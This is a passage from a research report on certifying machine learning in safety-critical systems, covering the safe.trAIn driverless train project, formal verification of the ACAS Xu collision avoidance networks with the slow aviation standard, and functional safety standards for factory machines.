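The partners began the safety argument by cataloguing everything specific to AI that could make the system dangerous. Siemens and Fraunhofer IKS led this work, and the resulting "Landscape of AI Safety Concerns" has 22 entries. It resembles the list of weaknesses from KI Absicherung. *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, lists KI Absicherung among the earlier projects that the partners could build on.

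A team works through the catalogue in four steps. It identifies the concerns that apply, breaks each one down for its own system, derives verifiable requirements, and chooses countermeasures and metrics for every phase from data collection to operation. Meller and colleagues demonstrate the steps using inaccurate labels as the example concern.

Label errors can hide the failures that the test should find, because labellers and networks tend to have trouble with the same people. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 people, and the labellers overlooked 20 because they were far away or in shadow. The network misses 5 of the 980 labelled people and 15 of the 20 unlabelled ones. Measured against the labels, it misses 0.5% and meets the 1% target, but it actually misses 2% of the people in the images.

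To address the concern, the partners set a goal of sufficiently accurate labels and divided it into three sub-goals, each with checkable requirements. To meet them, Siemens and Siemens Mobility developed a labelling process in which people inspect the labels and software checks them automatically. The partners also investigated how label accuracy affects the network's performance. The evidence goes into the safety case, where a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation links it to the original concern. Meller and colleagues describe this process but give no error rate for the finished labels, so readers can't judge how well it worked.

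One of the project's tools, equivalent class sets (ECS), can help find wrong labels. It compares every pair of examples in a dataset, which means about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 images. If two images are nearly alike but their labels differ greatly, one of the labels may be wrong. This is only a hint, because a person 600 metres away fills so few pixels that two images can look almost the same and rightly have different labels.

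According to Geerkens and Sieberichs, ECS and a related tool, QI², belong to a late-1990s method for developing neural networks. Thomas Waschulzik, one of the contacts for the Siemens Mobility report, also co-wrote the project's papers on both tools. The partners demonstrated QI² on a standard collection of handwritten digits, a much easier test than pictures of a railway line.

### Metrics, redundancy and a virtual test field

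The partners implemented 20 metrics for performance, robustness, explainability and data quality, and wrote a fact sheet on the uses and limits of each. Fraunhofer checked which safety aspects the metrics covered and where several measured much the same thing. At the start of the project, it found very few metrics for explainability.

Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg worked on uncertainty, among other topics. One method it investigated runs the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. If the answers vary a lot, the system should not rely on any of them. The university's *safe.trAIn Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* lists AMLAS and Borg's safety case for a learned component in a car among the literature it used, so both reached at least one team outside the car industry.

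The system's architecture combines cameras with laser scanners, and learned detectors with conventional ones. The idea is that these "dissimilar" paths fail in different situations. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches of track. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms on clear stretches |
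|---|---|---|
| Either detector reports an obstacle | 1% | 2% |
| Both detectors report an obstacle | 19% | 0.01% |

Siemens Mobility mixed the two rules to balance safety against needless stops. But the 1% figure no longer holds if fog blinds both detectors at once.

The partners tested the system mainly in a "virtual test field", software that feeds recorded and simulated scenes to the detectors, calculates the metrics and passes the results to the safety case. Siemens Mobility recorded the real scenes at a railway site in Berlin, where its test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars. When developers change a network, the software can repeat the tests and update the affected evidence. This would help with a problem car engineers described in Saeeda and Abraham's interviews, that their testing lagged behind their updates.

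The test data arrived late, as they had in KI Absicherung. Geerkens and Sieberichs write that labelled recordings were scarce and delayed, which made it harder to check the data and the networks. The assessors could not begin until near the end of the project, which needed three extra months.

### What the assessors found

TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic led the early work on what a safety case would have to show, and at the end it examined whether the finished sample showed it. The common safety method, EN 50126 and EN 50129 applied unchanged to the train as a whole, but its learned components raised difficulties.

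Röhrig suggests filling the gap left by EN 50716 with measures from ISO/IEC TR 5469 (a technical report on functional safety and AI), a German guideline on autonomous systems, or ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. But none of these documents gives a set of measures sufficient for a particular integrity level, so the developer has to show in each case that the measures work well enough. The assessors also couldn't simply adopt acceptance criteria from driver assistance in cars or from European guidance for aircraft, because the train's system has to replace the driver entirely.

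The table summarises their findings on the sample safety case:

| Part of the safety case | Finding | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria and limits | Not yet convincing | Good reasons for choosing them |
| Heat maps of what influenced the network | Not yet convincing | An interpretation that depends less on the viewer |
| Tests | Not yet convincing | Enough tests, and proof that they represent real operation |
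| Dissimilar paths | Considered but not put into practice | An analysis showing that they are effective |
| Combination of components | Unclear whether it improves performance | A closer analysis of the whole system |
| Development tools | Not examined | Proof that the tools can be trusted |
| Detection performance | Too weak for the intended use | A system that detects obstacles reliably enough |

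The development tools are a bigger gap than they may seem, because training runs on them. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* notes that errors introduced through these tools are harder to discover than in conventional development. It also reports that the system did not achieve the required range of 600 metres.

The assessors' most original contribution is an extra section for the safety case, which they called "section 2½". In a safety case under EN 50129, section 2 of the technical report argues that the system works correctly, and section 3 deals with faults such as a broken component. Neither section suits the case where a network overlooks a person although nothing is faulty. Programmers can usually correct a dangerous error in ordinary software, but retraining a network on more images of the situation it got wrong may make it fail in another. Some known dangerous errors may therefore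 remain, and the developer has to discuss them in section 2½.

This is a sensible change because it forces developers to disclose known failures, but it doesn't specify how many are acceptable. Röhrig adds that the error rate measured in tests is weak evidence of how the system will perform in real operation if the tests are few and may not be representative.

The two sides describe the outcome differently. According to Meller and colleagues, the assessment found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. They also write that the partners validated the technical concepts in realistic scenarios. Röhrig and Walter (2025), in the summary sheet to the *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, conclude that the detection performance rules out the intended use. The accounts are compatible, since the assessors liked the method but criticised how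 the partners carried it out. But someone who read only the Siemens Mobility report could easily think the system was much closer to approval than it was.

The assessors' version is probably more reliable, because they were critical even though they had some reason to be kind. They were partners in the project and had helped define its requirements. The long list of gaps doesn't mean that the project failed on its own terms, though, because Siemens Mobility had said from the start that it wanted neither a finished product nor a complete safety case.

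### Did the assessors hold the method back?

Developers could reasonably complain about the rules that assessors apply. EN 50716 advises against machine learning because it lacks an accepted practice, but a practice can hardly become accepted if companies avoid it. Röhrig himself thinks the standard has strengthened the railway industry's reservations. The assessors also asked for more representative tests without saying how many would be enough, which makes it hard for a company to budget for them.

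In this case, however, the assessors mostly found that evidence was missing. The detectors' range was too short, and no change to the standard would have made the train safe. Some of the other gaps, such as the untested tools and the unclear benefit of combining detectors, would also matter to a careful manufacturer that needed no approval.

A system that met the 1% target in 300 staged encounters would be much harder to assess, because the assessor would have to decide whether dummies at a test site are enough like real people on real lines. Röhrig and TÜV NORD both write that assessing learned components depends less on checking conformity with rules and more on expert judgement. Experts might disagree about whether to accept the evidence, and a cautious assessor could well refuse a system that is safer than a human driver. The safe.trAIn project did not get far enough to test this.

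Assessors can also pass knowledge between researchers and industry. The Düsseldorf researchers had to present and defend their methods to the TÜV experts, which taught them what a data-quality tool must provide for a safety case. TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic exchanged experience with KI Absicherung and two other projects at a colloquium. The company can apply what it learned to the next manufacturer's system, although it put the detailed results of the trial assessment in a separate project report.

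### What the partners kept

Siemens Mobility filed 25 patent applications during the project, some of them jointly with Siemens. It still uses the project's labelling process to prepare data. This is the clearest case of a company adopting one of the project's methods, but no public record links the process to a train on sale. Meller and colleagues also say that a European rail research project accepted their high-level architecture as a reference.

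Siemens Mobility may have lost some of the project's knowledge as people left. Staff turnover was so high that the company twice asked to move project funds so it could bring in outside specialists. These specialists could take what they learned to other companies, but Siemens Mobility may find it harder to build on work its own employees did not do.

TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic expects the greatest benefit from two published specifications. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications, so that manufacturers, operators, assessors and researchers use them with the same meaning. It contains no technical requirements for algorithms or tests. Siemens Mobility proposed it, and TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic chaired the group that wrote it. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which Fraunhofer initiated and led, explains how to describe a train's operational design domain, including the track, weather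 and traffic rules.

The safety argument itself did not become a standard. Röhrig considers it too specific to this application to generalise and expects future projects to need their own arguments too. Terminology came first, which again fits Blind and Gauch's model. Companies and an applied institute led the work on both documents and the universities contributed, as this report's third prediction would suggest.

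The partners have continued to publish since the project ended. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) presented the lessons from Siemens' point of view in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, at a safety conference in June 2025. VDE's final report, *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy et al., 2026), entered the repository of Germany's national science library in March 2026, a year after the project finished.

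Siemens Mobility has carried the description of operating conditions over to a follow-up project, AutomatedTrain. The project is equipping two trains with sensors to show that they can drive themselves between sidings and the places where passenger service begins or ends. Empty trains are an easier first application because no passengers can be hurt, but they still have to detect people on the track.

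The catalogue of concerns, the metrics and the sample safety case reached stage 2, because Siemens Mobility tried them on its own recordings and prototype. The terminology and the description of operating conditions reached stage 3. The assessors asked for evidence much as they would at stage 4, but nobody had applied for approval, so they were not deciding whether to issue a certificate.

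## Aircraft: formal verification and the wait for a certification standard

The assessors of the driverless train wanted more tests but could not say how many would be enough. Formal verification is an alternative for some small neural networks. A computer proves that the network gives an acceptable answer to every input within a stated range. Researchers did this in 2017 for a prototype of a real aircraft system. In late October 2026, the aviation industry was still drafting the standard for certifying learned components.

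### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones, part of a family of systems under development as successors to TCAS, which all large airliners must carry. ACAS Xu takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It gives one of five answers: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

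The developers had worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers. The developers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 megabytes. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of the paper's five authors, had also worked on the networks.

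Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for values between the entries. Earlier testing of the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the formula from the background section, even no failures in that many random encounters would only show that the system fails in fewer than one in 500,000.

### How the verifier works

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. If engineers knew which units had positive sums, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers can solve quickly with the simplex method. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and zero outputs, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

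Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

1. The engineer states a property, and the program searches for an input that violates it.
2. The program writes the network as linear equations and looks for values that satisfy them, at first allowing a unit's output to disagree with its input.
3. It repairs these disagreements one at a time.
4. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two. It assumes first that the unit is active, then that it is inactive.
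5. Meanwhile it narrows the range of values each unit can take. A unit whose input can only be negative is certainly inactive, so the program doesn't have to split on it.
6. The search ends with an input that violates the property, or with a contradiction in every branch. In the second case, the property holds.

A network with two units can show how a proof works. The first unit receives the input x, the second receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of theirs. The goal is to prove that no input between 0 and 0.4 produces an output of 0.5 or more. The first unit passes on at most 0.4, and the second passes on 0 because it never receives a positive number. The output is therefore at most 0.4 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range, and the proof requires no splits.

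Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the units in the ACAS Xu networks before the narrowed ranges determined the rest. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large network.

### What the proofs covered

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some of them on many networks. These are six of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
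|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft straight ahead (first version) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| The same (second version) | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
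| After "weak left" and with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| No strong turns with large vertical separation | 1 | No answer in time | – |

In 171 checks across all ten properties, Reluplex proved the property 130 times, found a violation 36 times and timed out 5 times. General-purpose solvers did far worse on eight simpler questions. Two of them answered none within four hours, while Reluplex answered each question in under 100 seconds.

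The 35 networks that sometimes ranked "clear of conflict" last violated a property that the engineers had specified wrongly. Their behavior was acceptable because they tend to repeat their previous advice. The "weak left" violation was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain it.

A proof covers only the range the engineer wrote down. The first version of the property about an aircraft straight ahead covers only cases where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the drone, with each flying at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to help much. The proof is valid, but it does not cover the same encounter ten seconds earlier.

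Katz and colleagues also point out that their program rounds numbers, so it doesn't strictly guarantee its results. They didn't prove that a drone following the advice avoids collisions, which would require combining the proofs with a model of how the aircraft move.

### Better verifiers, harder properties

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. An annual competition has tested them since 2020, with the ACAS Xu networks among the standard problems, and the leading programs now solve most of these within a couple of minutes each. Some can handle networks with millions of weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), from November, extends the original method to convolutional networks, which are often used to process camera images.

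It is hard, however, to specify what to prove about a network that processes camera images. ACAS Xu has only a few inputs with a clear physical meaning, and the lookup table specifies the right answer. Nobody has such a table for recognising people in images. Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer, but they can't prove that the network recognises every person on a runway, even with faster verifiers.

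No certified aircraft is publicly known to use the ACAS Xu networks or similar ones. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report published in June, describes great potential for learned components in collision avoidance and flight control, but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

### Why certification is the gate

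An airline can't fly passengers in an aircraft that the authorities have not certified. For large aircraft, failures that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which authorities usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this through flight experience alone, a company would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take ten thousand aircraft 82 years at ten hours a day.

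For aircraft software, as for car software, engineers rely on a strict development process instead of a measured failure rate. The main document for this process is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The worse the consequences of a failure, the stricter the development assurance level (DAL), with A the strictest. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment, a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A in a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C in many light aircraft.

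DO-178C requires engineers to trace the code to written requirements and to test it thoroughly. At level A, if a warning depends on low altitude and a raised landing gear, the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. These rules are poorly suited to neural networks. A network's code consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with 0, so a handful of tests can exercise every line. But the network's behavior depends on its weights. Each ACAS Xu network has roughly 13,000, and nobody can say which requirement any one weight serves.

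*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found no method for certifying safety-critical software based on machine learning. It mentions a proposal by the FAA, the American aviation authority, to judge a system by three broad properties: whether its intended behaviour is right, whether it behaves as intended, and whether anything beyond the intended behaviour is harmless. The proposal had no clear checklist, and companies had not widely adopted it at the time.

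### A regulator works with a start-up

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by studying a concrete product idea with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing camera systems to help pilots land and notice other aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, their study produced the first proposed guidelines for the safety of machine learning in aircraft. EASA and Daedalean published a report on the study in 2020 and a second report in 2021.

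The central idea was "learning assurance", which extends the V model of development to a W. Engineers first set requirements for the data and the network, then train the network and check whether it performs well on data it has not seen. In the second half, they convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer, check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour, and test the result against the original requirements. An authority can therefore inspect the work at each step, even though nobody can interpret the network's weights.

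The collaboration gave EASA a real system to think about, and Daedalean learned early what the authority would ask. The risk was that guidance based on one company's product might suit that company best. Later research involved more organisations. EASA managed a two-year project on machine learning approval, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, in which Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet EASA's learning assurance objectives.

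EASA turned these ideas into a series of "concept papers". The first covered Level 1 systems, which assist people, and the second added Level 2, in which people and AI work together. The latest, from June 2026, also covers Level 3 (advanced automation) and networks that learn by trial and error. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

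In its 2020 road map, EASA called for the first certified AI component by 2025. In the second half of 2026, even the general rules were still only a proposal.

### The joint committee and its dates

Companies also need a detailed standard that authorities accept as a way of meeting the rules. In June 2019, EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee, known as WG-114 and G-34, to develop one. Airbus and Thales employees have chaired the European side. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) presented the group's plans to AI researchers at one of their main conferences.

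The committee's main document is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, a 2020 opinion piece, gives the original goal as a well-supported means of compliance by autumn 2022. In August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The target changed to the third quarter in EUROCAE's annual report, and by late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the last day of the year.

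| Document | Planned | Published or latest target |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of concerns | Within six months of the start | April 2021 |
| Taxonomy | – | December 2024 |
| Main standard, ED-324/ARP6983 | Autumn 2022 | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |
| Worked use cases | Second quarter of 2026 | Draft, target 30 June 2027 |

The main standard is therefore at least four years late. As with cars and trains, terminology came before requirements.

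The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need, and treats it as a single unit, so engineers know where the ordinary rules stop and the new ones start. The draft also covers formal methods. In EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025), committee members from Boeing and Collins Aerospace discuss how the draft uses them.

The first issue of the standard will apply only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. If a hazard analysis puts a collision avoidance network at level A or B, the manufacturer can't use the standard for it, no matter how many of the network's properties have been proved. In many light aircraft, level C can be enough even when a failure would be catastrophic, so the limit excludes far fewer networks.

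### What members say about the delay

The committee has not published one overall explanation for the delay, but its members' accounts suggest several causes. One is the difficulty of the subject. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the statement of concerns, examined whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning and what a new one would need. According to the committee's 2025 slides, the statement found that existing standards assume software that people design for other people to read.

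Disagreement also delayed the standard. SAE Update (2024) reports "excellent progress" over several years in resolving "conflicting views". By then the committee had held 24 plenary meetings, and about 40 members attended the 24th in person and more than 100 online. The committee already had over 500 members in 2020. A committee this large is more likely to notice a mistake, but it also has more objections to settle.

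The review process also takes time. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, brought in about 1,800 comments. Discussing each for ten minutes would take the committee 300 hours, or about eight working weeks, and its members also have other jobs. EUROCAE opened its own consultation in August and also received extensive comments. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

Some members may have wanted to go slowly. In *Standards for AI/ML and Emerging Technologies* (2023), Natasha Neogi of NASA argued for a "measured approach that yields sound results", adding "First versus Best". She thinks a standard requires a deep understanding of the technology and of the limits of current ways to measure it.

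The committee may also have made its task harder by drafting a standard that covers networks for almost any purpose, both in aircraft and in ground systems such as air traffic control. EUROCAE's description of the group's task refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI, but a finished ACAS Xu network always gives the same output for the same input. A short standard for small networks that imitate a known table would have been much easier to agree on. Nobody wrote one, perhaps because it would have helped fewer companies.

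### Two research programmes in between

DEEL, short for "dependable and explainable learning", is a French and Canadian research programme centred on Toulouse and Montreal. IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute in Toulouse, where Airbus has its headquarters, leads the French side. Public funders and four companies, Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier, paid for Tambon's review through the Canadian side.

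In 2021, DEEL published a white paper on the challenges of certifying machine learning. Christophe Gabreau of Airbus, then co-chair of the standards committee, co-wrote it. A year later, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* reviewed the white paper and EASA's guidance, then presented the development process meant to form the core of the new standard. It is hard to say which ideas came from DEEL, but its research clearly had a route into the standard, and that route again depended on a person who worked on both.

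The German project KIEZ 4.0 took a less direct route. It was publicly funded and ran from September 2020 to December 2023. Its partners included Airbus, the German air traffic control company DFS, the University of Stuttgart and three Fraunhofer institutes. One of the institutes, Fraunhofer IAIS, had also coordinated the science in KI Absicherung. Fraunhofer's share of the work was 57.5 person-months, according to *KIEZ 4.0* (Gannamaneni, Gala and colleagues, 2024).

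The Fraunhofer institutes built a demonstrator that predicts the flight paths and arrival times of aircraft approaching an airport. An airport could use these predictions to assign parking positions. The institutes then put the demonstrator through a trial certification process based on EASA's concept paper, checking the data, measuring uncertainty and trying to mislead the network with altered inputs. One work package was for comparing the results with EASA's approach.

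A wrong arrival time is only a nuisance, so the demonstrator can't show whether the same evidence would be enough for a collision avoidance system. It was still useful because it tested EASA's guidance on a working system while EASA was revising it. A DEEL member helped lead the standards committee, while KIEZ 4.0 mostly applied EASA's existing guidance.

### The research that came too early

Borg and colleagues found in a 2018 review that aerospace research on neural networks had peaked between 2002 and 2007, years before carmakers took an interest. Much of it concerned flight controllers that keep learning during flight. NASA, for example, flew a modified F-15 fighter whose neural networks were meant to help the pilot keep control if the aircraft was damaged.

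Little of this work seems to have reached today's standards. DO-178C came out in 2011 with supplements on formal methods and other techniques, but none on neural networks. The first issue of ED-324 excludes networks that learn during operation, the subject of the F-15 research. The 34 works that Katz and colleagues cite include nothing from those years on neural networks in aircraft. The earlier researchers may have influenced people in ways citations don't show, but their methods were for a kind of network that authorities still don't want to approve.

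### Prudence or a failure of transfer

One argument for the slow pace is that an error in a certification standard could affect thousands of aircraft. The committee says its level C limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Most of the methods it had to judge were also changing quickly, and a standard finished in 2022 would have predated much of the progress in verification.

But the delay has drawbacks too. Learned components could prevent some accidents, and smaller companies can hardly plan a product without knowing what evidence the authorities will want. Waiting also doesn't produce the missing evidence by itself. The FAA prefers to learn from one application at a time, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. An engineer quoted there thinks authorities can judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural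 network.

For camera-based networks, prudence is the better explanation, because nobody yet knows how to specify what they should detect. It is less convincing for ACAS Xu, whose networks had a specification that researchers could check them against by 2017. A manufacturer could have taken the proofs to an authority without waiting for the committee. No company is known to have done so, which suggests that demand was also weak. The lookup table works, and a computer with more memory may be easier to certify than a new kind of software.

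Nine years is also not unusually long, since software ideas have typically taken 15 to 20 years to reach products. The large errors in the committee's own forecasts are more worrying, because companies and regulators based plans on them.

Learning assurance has reached stage 3 through EASA's written guidance, and EASA's rules could take it to stage 4. Formal verification of neural networks has reached stage 2 at most. Researchers have demonstrated it on prototype networks for a real aircraft system, but no manufacturer is known to have used it to get a product certified. It will reach stage 3 in aviation when the committee publishes ED-324, if the passages on formal methods are kept after the last round of comments.

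## Factory machines: safety standards that leave out machine learning

The developers of ACAS Xu could keep their lookup table instead of getting a neural network certified. Makers of factory robots can avoid certifying a network even more easily. A mobile robot that carries parts through a factory must stop for people, and a laser scanner that uses no machine learning can make it stop. The maker can add a neural network to help the robot find its way and still rely on the scanner for safety. The maker can then sell the robot without having to apply any of the research on making neural networks safe.

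### Why the scanner gets the safety job

A robot's safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the area ahead and measures how long the light takes to come back. If anything is closer than a set distance, the robot stops. The scanner doesn't need to tell a person from a box, because the robot stops for both. Its task can be stated in one sentence, and engineers can test it with a rod about as thick as a leg.

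The distance depends on the robot's speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, and the braking rate a:

d = vt + v² / (2a).

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², has a stopping distance d of about 1.4 metres. At half the speed, d is about 0.4 metres. If a neural network detects a worker ten metres away in camera images, it can slow the robot or send it down another aisle, so the robot avoids an abrupt stop and loses less time. If the network misses the worker, the scanner still stops the robot. The safety argument then has to cover only the scanner, the brakes and the connection between them, and show that the network can't interfere with any of these.

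This design puts a simple monitor around a component that nobody can verify. It works here because most of the network's dangerous mistakes end with the robot too close to something, which a scanner can measure. Under the same rule, a car at 100 km/h would have to brake for every object within about 50 metres, including guard rails.

Leaving out machine learning has drawbacks. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a plain emergency stop ignores the situation, so the robot often stands still when it could have driven around the person. A typical scanner also covers only one horizontal slice near the floor and can miss a load that sticks out at chest height, which a neural network might detect. Beining (2021), in *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, gives the example of a camera system that detects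 when workers disable the protective devices on a robot. Such a system could reduce a risk that companies currently accept, even if it made mistakes. But a maker that claims this benefit in its safety documents has to prove that the network delivers it, so leaving the claim out is cheaper.

### Why integrity levels do not carry over

Both publications come from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. Its partners were the software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, the German computer science society, the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and two university groups. For factories, the partners examined how a manufacturer could show that a neural network is safe enough to perform a safety function itself.

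Under EN ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, a maker first tries to remove a hazard through design, for example with a weaker motor. It then adds protective devices such as light barriers, and finally warns users about the remaining risk. If a protective device depends on electronics or software, the maker also has to follow the tables of measures for the device's safety integrity level.

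One solution would be to write new tables for machine learning. According to Adler and Klaes, the measures in those tables should work as well as the measures for ordinary software at the same safety level. But engineers apply the standards' failure targets only to random hardware faults, so a committee writing a table for neural networks would have no software failure target to match.

The other obstacle is that networks make too many errors. A level 4 function must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of networks on common classification tasks at one in ten to one in 1,000, even after developers apply many of the usual measures.

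The gap is smaller for most machines than level 4 suggests, since the machinery version of the standard stops at level 3. An error rate of one in 1,000 would be good enough for level 2, the level the safe.trAIn partners chose for their train, because a train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. A factory robot, however, might have to stop for people ten times an hour. For functions used that often, IEC 61508 sets its targets per hour, and level 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A network that overlooks one person in 1,000 would fail about once in 100 hours, which is 10,000 times too often.

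### A safety case instead of a table

Adler and Klaes propose that the maker write a safety case for each machine, arguing that the chosen measures are sufficient. In their outline, the maker must first show that it avoided learned components as far as reasonably practicable and limited the harm a failure could do, for example with plausibility checks. The maker then argues that the network's failure probability is as low as reasonably practicable and meets a stated target.

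A robot in an ordinary hall would fail the first condition because a scanner is sufficient there. The proposal therefore supports bypassing the network wherever a conventional device is good enough. The proposal is more useful for machines such as robots in open yards, which have to predict the movements of cyclists and vehicles.

The supplier, the maker and the operating company would each write part of the safety case. For example, the supplier of an infrared camera that detects workers might base its part on the assumption that the camera can pick up body heat through clothes. If the maker can't guarantee that, the operating company may have to restrict what workers wear. The maker can also attach a measurement to each assumption and check after the sale whether it still holds. A conventional standard doesn't spell out this kind of reasoning, so engineers can follow every rule without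 noticing that the rules assume simple protective functions.

### What the experts found difficult

ExamAI discussed the proposal with people from industry, assessors, accident insurers, authorities, trade unions and standards bodies. In the acknowledgements, Beining thanks Patrik Feth of Sick, which makes safety scanners; André Steimers of the German accident insurers' research institute; and Gesina Schwalbe of Continental, who later presented KI Absicherung's approach to the car industry.

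According to Beining, people agreed that safety cases were a suitable approach but not on how to structure them. The discussions raised several practical problems:

- Two auditors may judge the same safety case differently, because there are no agreed criteria for accepting one. Adler and Klaes cite research that found no plausible justification for relying on numerical measures of confidence, such as the one Valeo tried.
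- An auditor without experience of the particular kind of machine may be too easily convinced by a neat argument. Fixed criteria would help, but they could also turn the safety case into routine paperwork.
- Suppliers would have to reveal trade secrets.
- A checklist takes less thought, so it can be faster and cheaper. This matters most to small manufacturers.
- Few people know both safety engineering and machine learning well.

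Neither publication attributes these points to individuals, so it isn't clear whether the insurers were more sceptical than the manufacturers.

Beining also describes a vicious circle in which makers won't widely use learned safety functions until there is an accepted way to prove them safe, but standards committees need experience from actual use to develop one. Committees writing the older machine standards could draw on years of such experience. ExamAI recommended publicly supported trials, funding for experts to work on standards, and training to bring the two professions together. The funding recommendation fits Blind's finding that researchers have little professional reason to join committees.

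In 2022, Adler and Klaes found that people in mining, agriculture and manufacturing almost completely neglected safety cases in practice. They suggest that the risks in these industries are usually lower and that makers have less need for AI in safety functions. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 on autonomous systems is an exception among the standards, because the safety case is one of its key concepts.

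### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The robot with the scanner is an example of the second case.

The document distinguishes usage levels by how much influence the AI has on safety. The examples here are invented:

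| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make its decisions | A network triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to make its decisions | A network checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | An AI tool helps to write or test the stop software |
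| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it | A network chooses the route, which affects how often the scanner has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network reads shelf labels on a separate computer |

The level greatly affects cost. At A1, the maker has to justify the network itself. At D, the network needs no special safety measures for AI, but the maker has to show that the separation works. Most route-planning networks would be at C, because if a bad network steers the machine towards people more often, the scanner has to act more often and has more chances to fail.

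The document also puts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They aren't sufficient for Class II, but developers can fill the gaps with known methods. No sufficient set of methods is known for Class III. A team looks for gaps at three stages: collecting the data, deriving the model from it, and producing outputs.

ISO and IEC are turning this technical report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with one part for requirements, one for guidance and one for examples. The requirements part became an official project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC, and the comment period on a draft of the examples part ended on 11 April 2026. *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, shows that the whole series was still under development in July.

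### The EU's rules for machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex I requires an outside assessment for safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, and for machines with such systems built in. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that software can also be a safety component.

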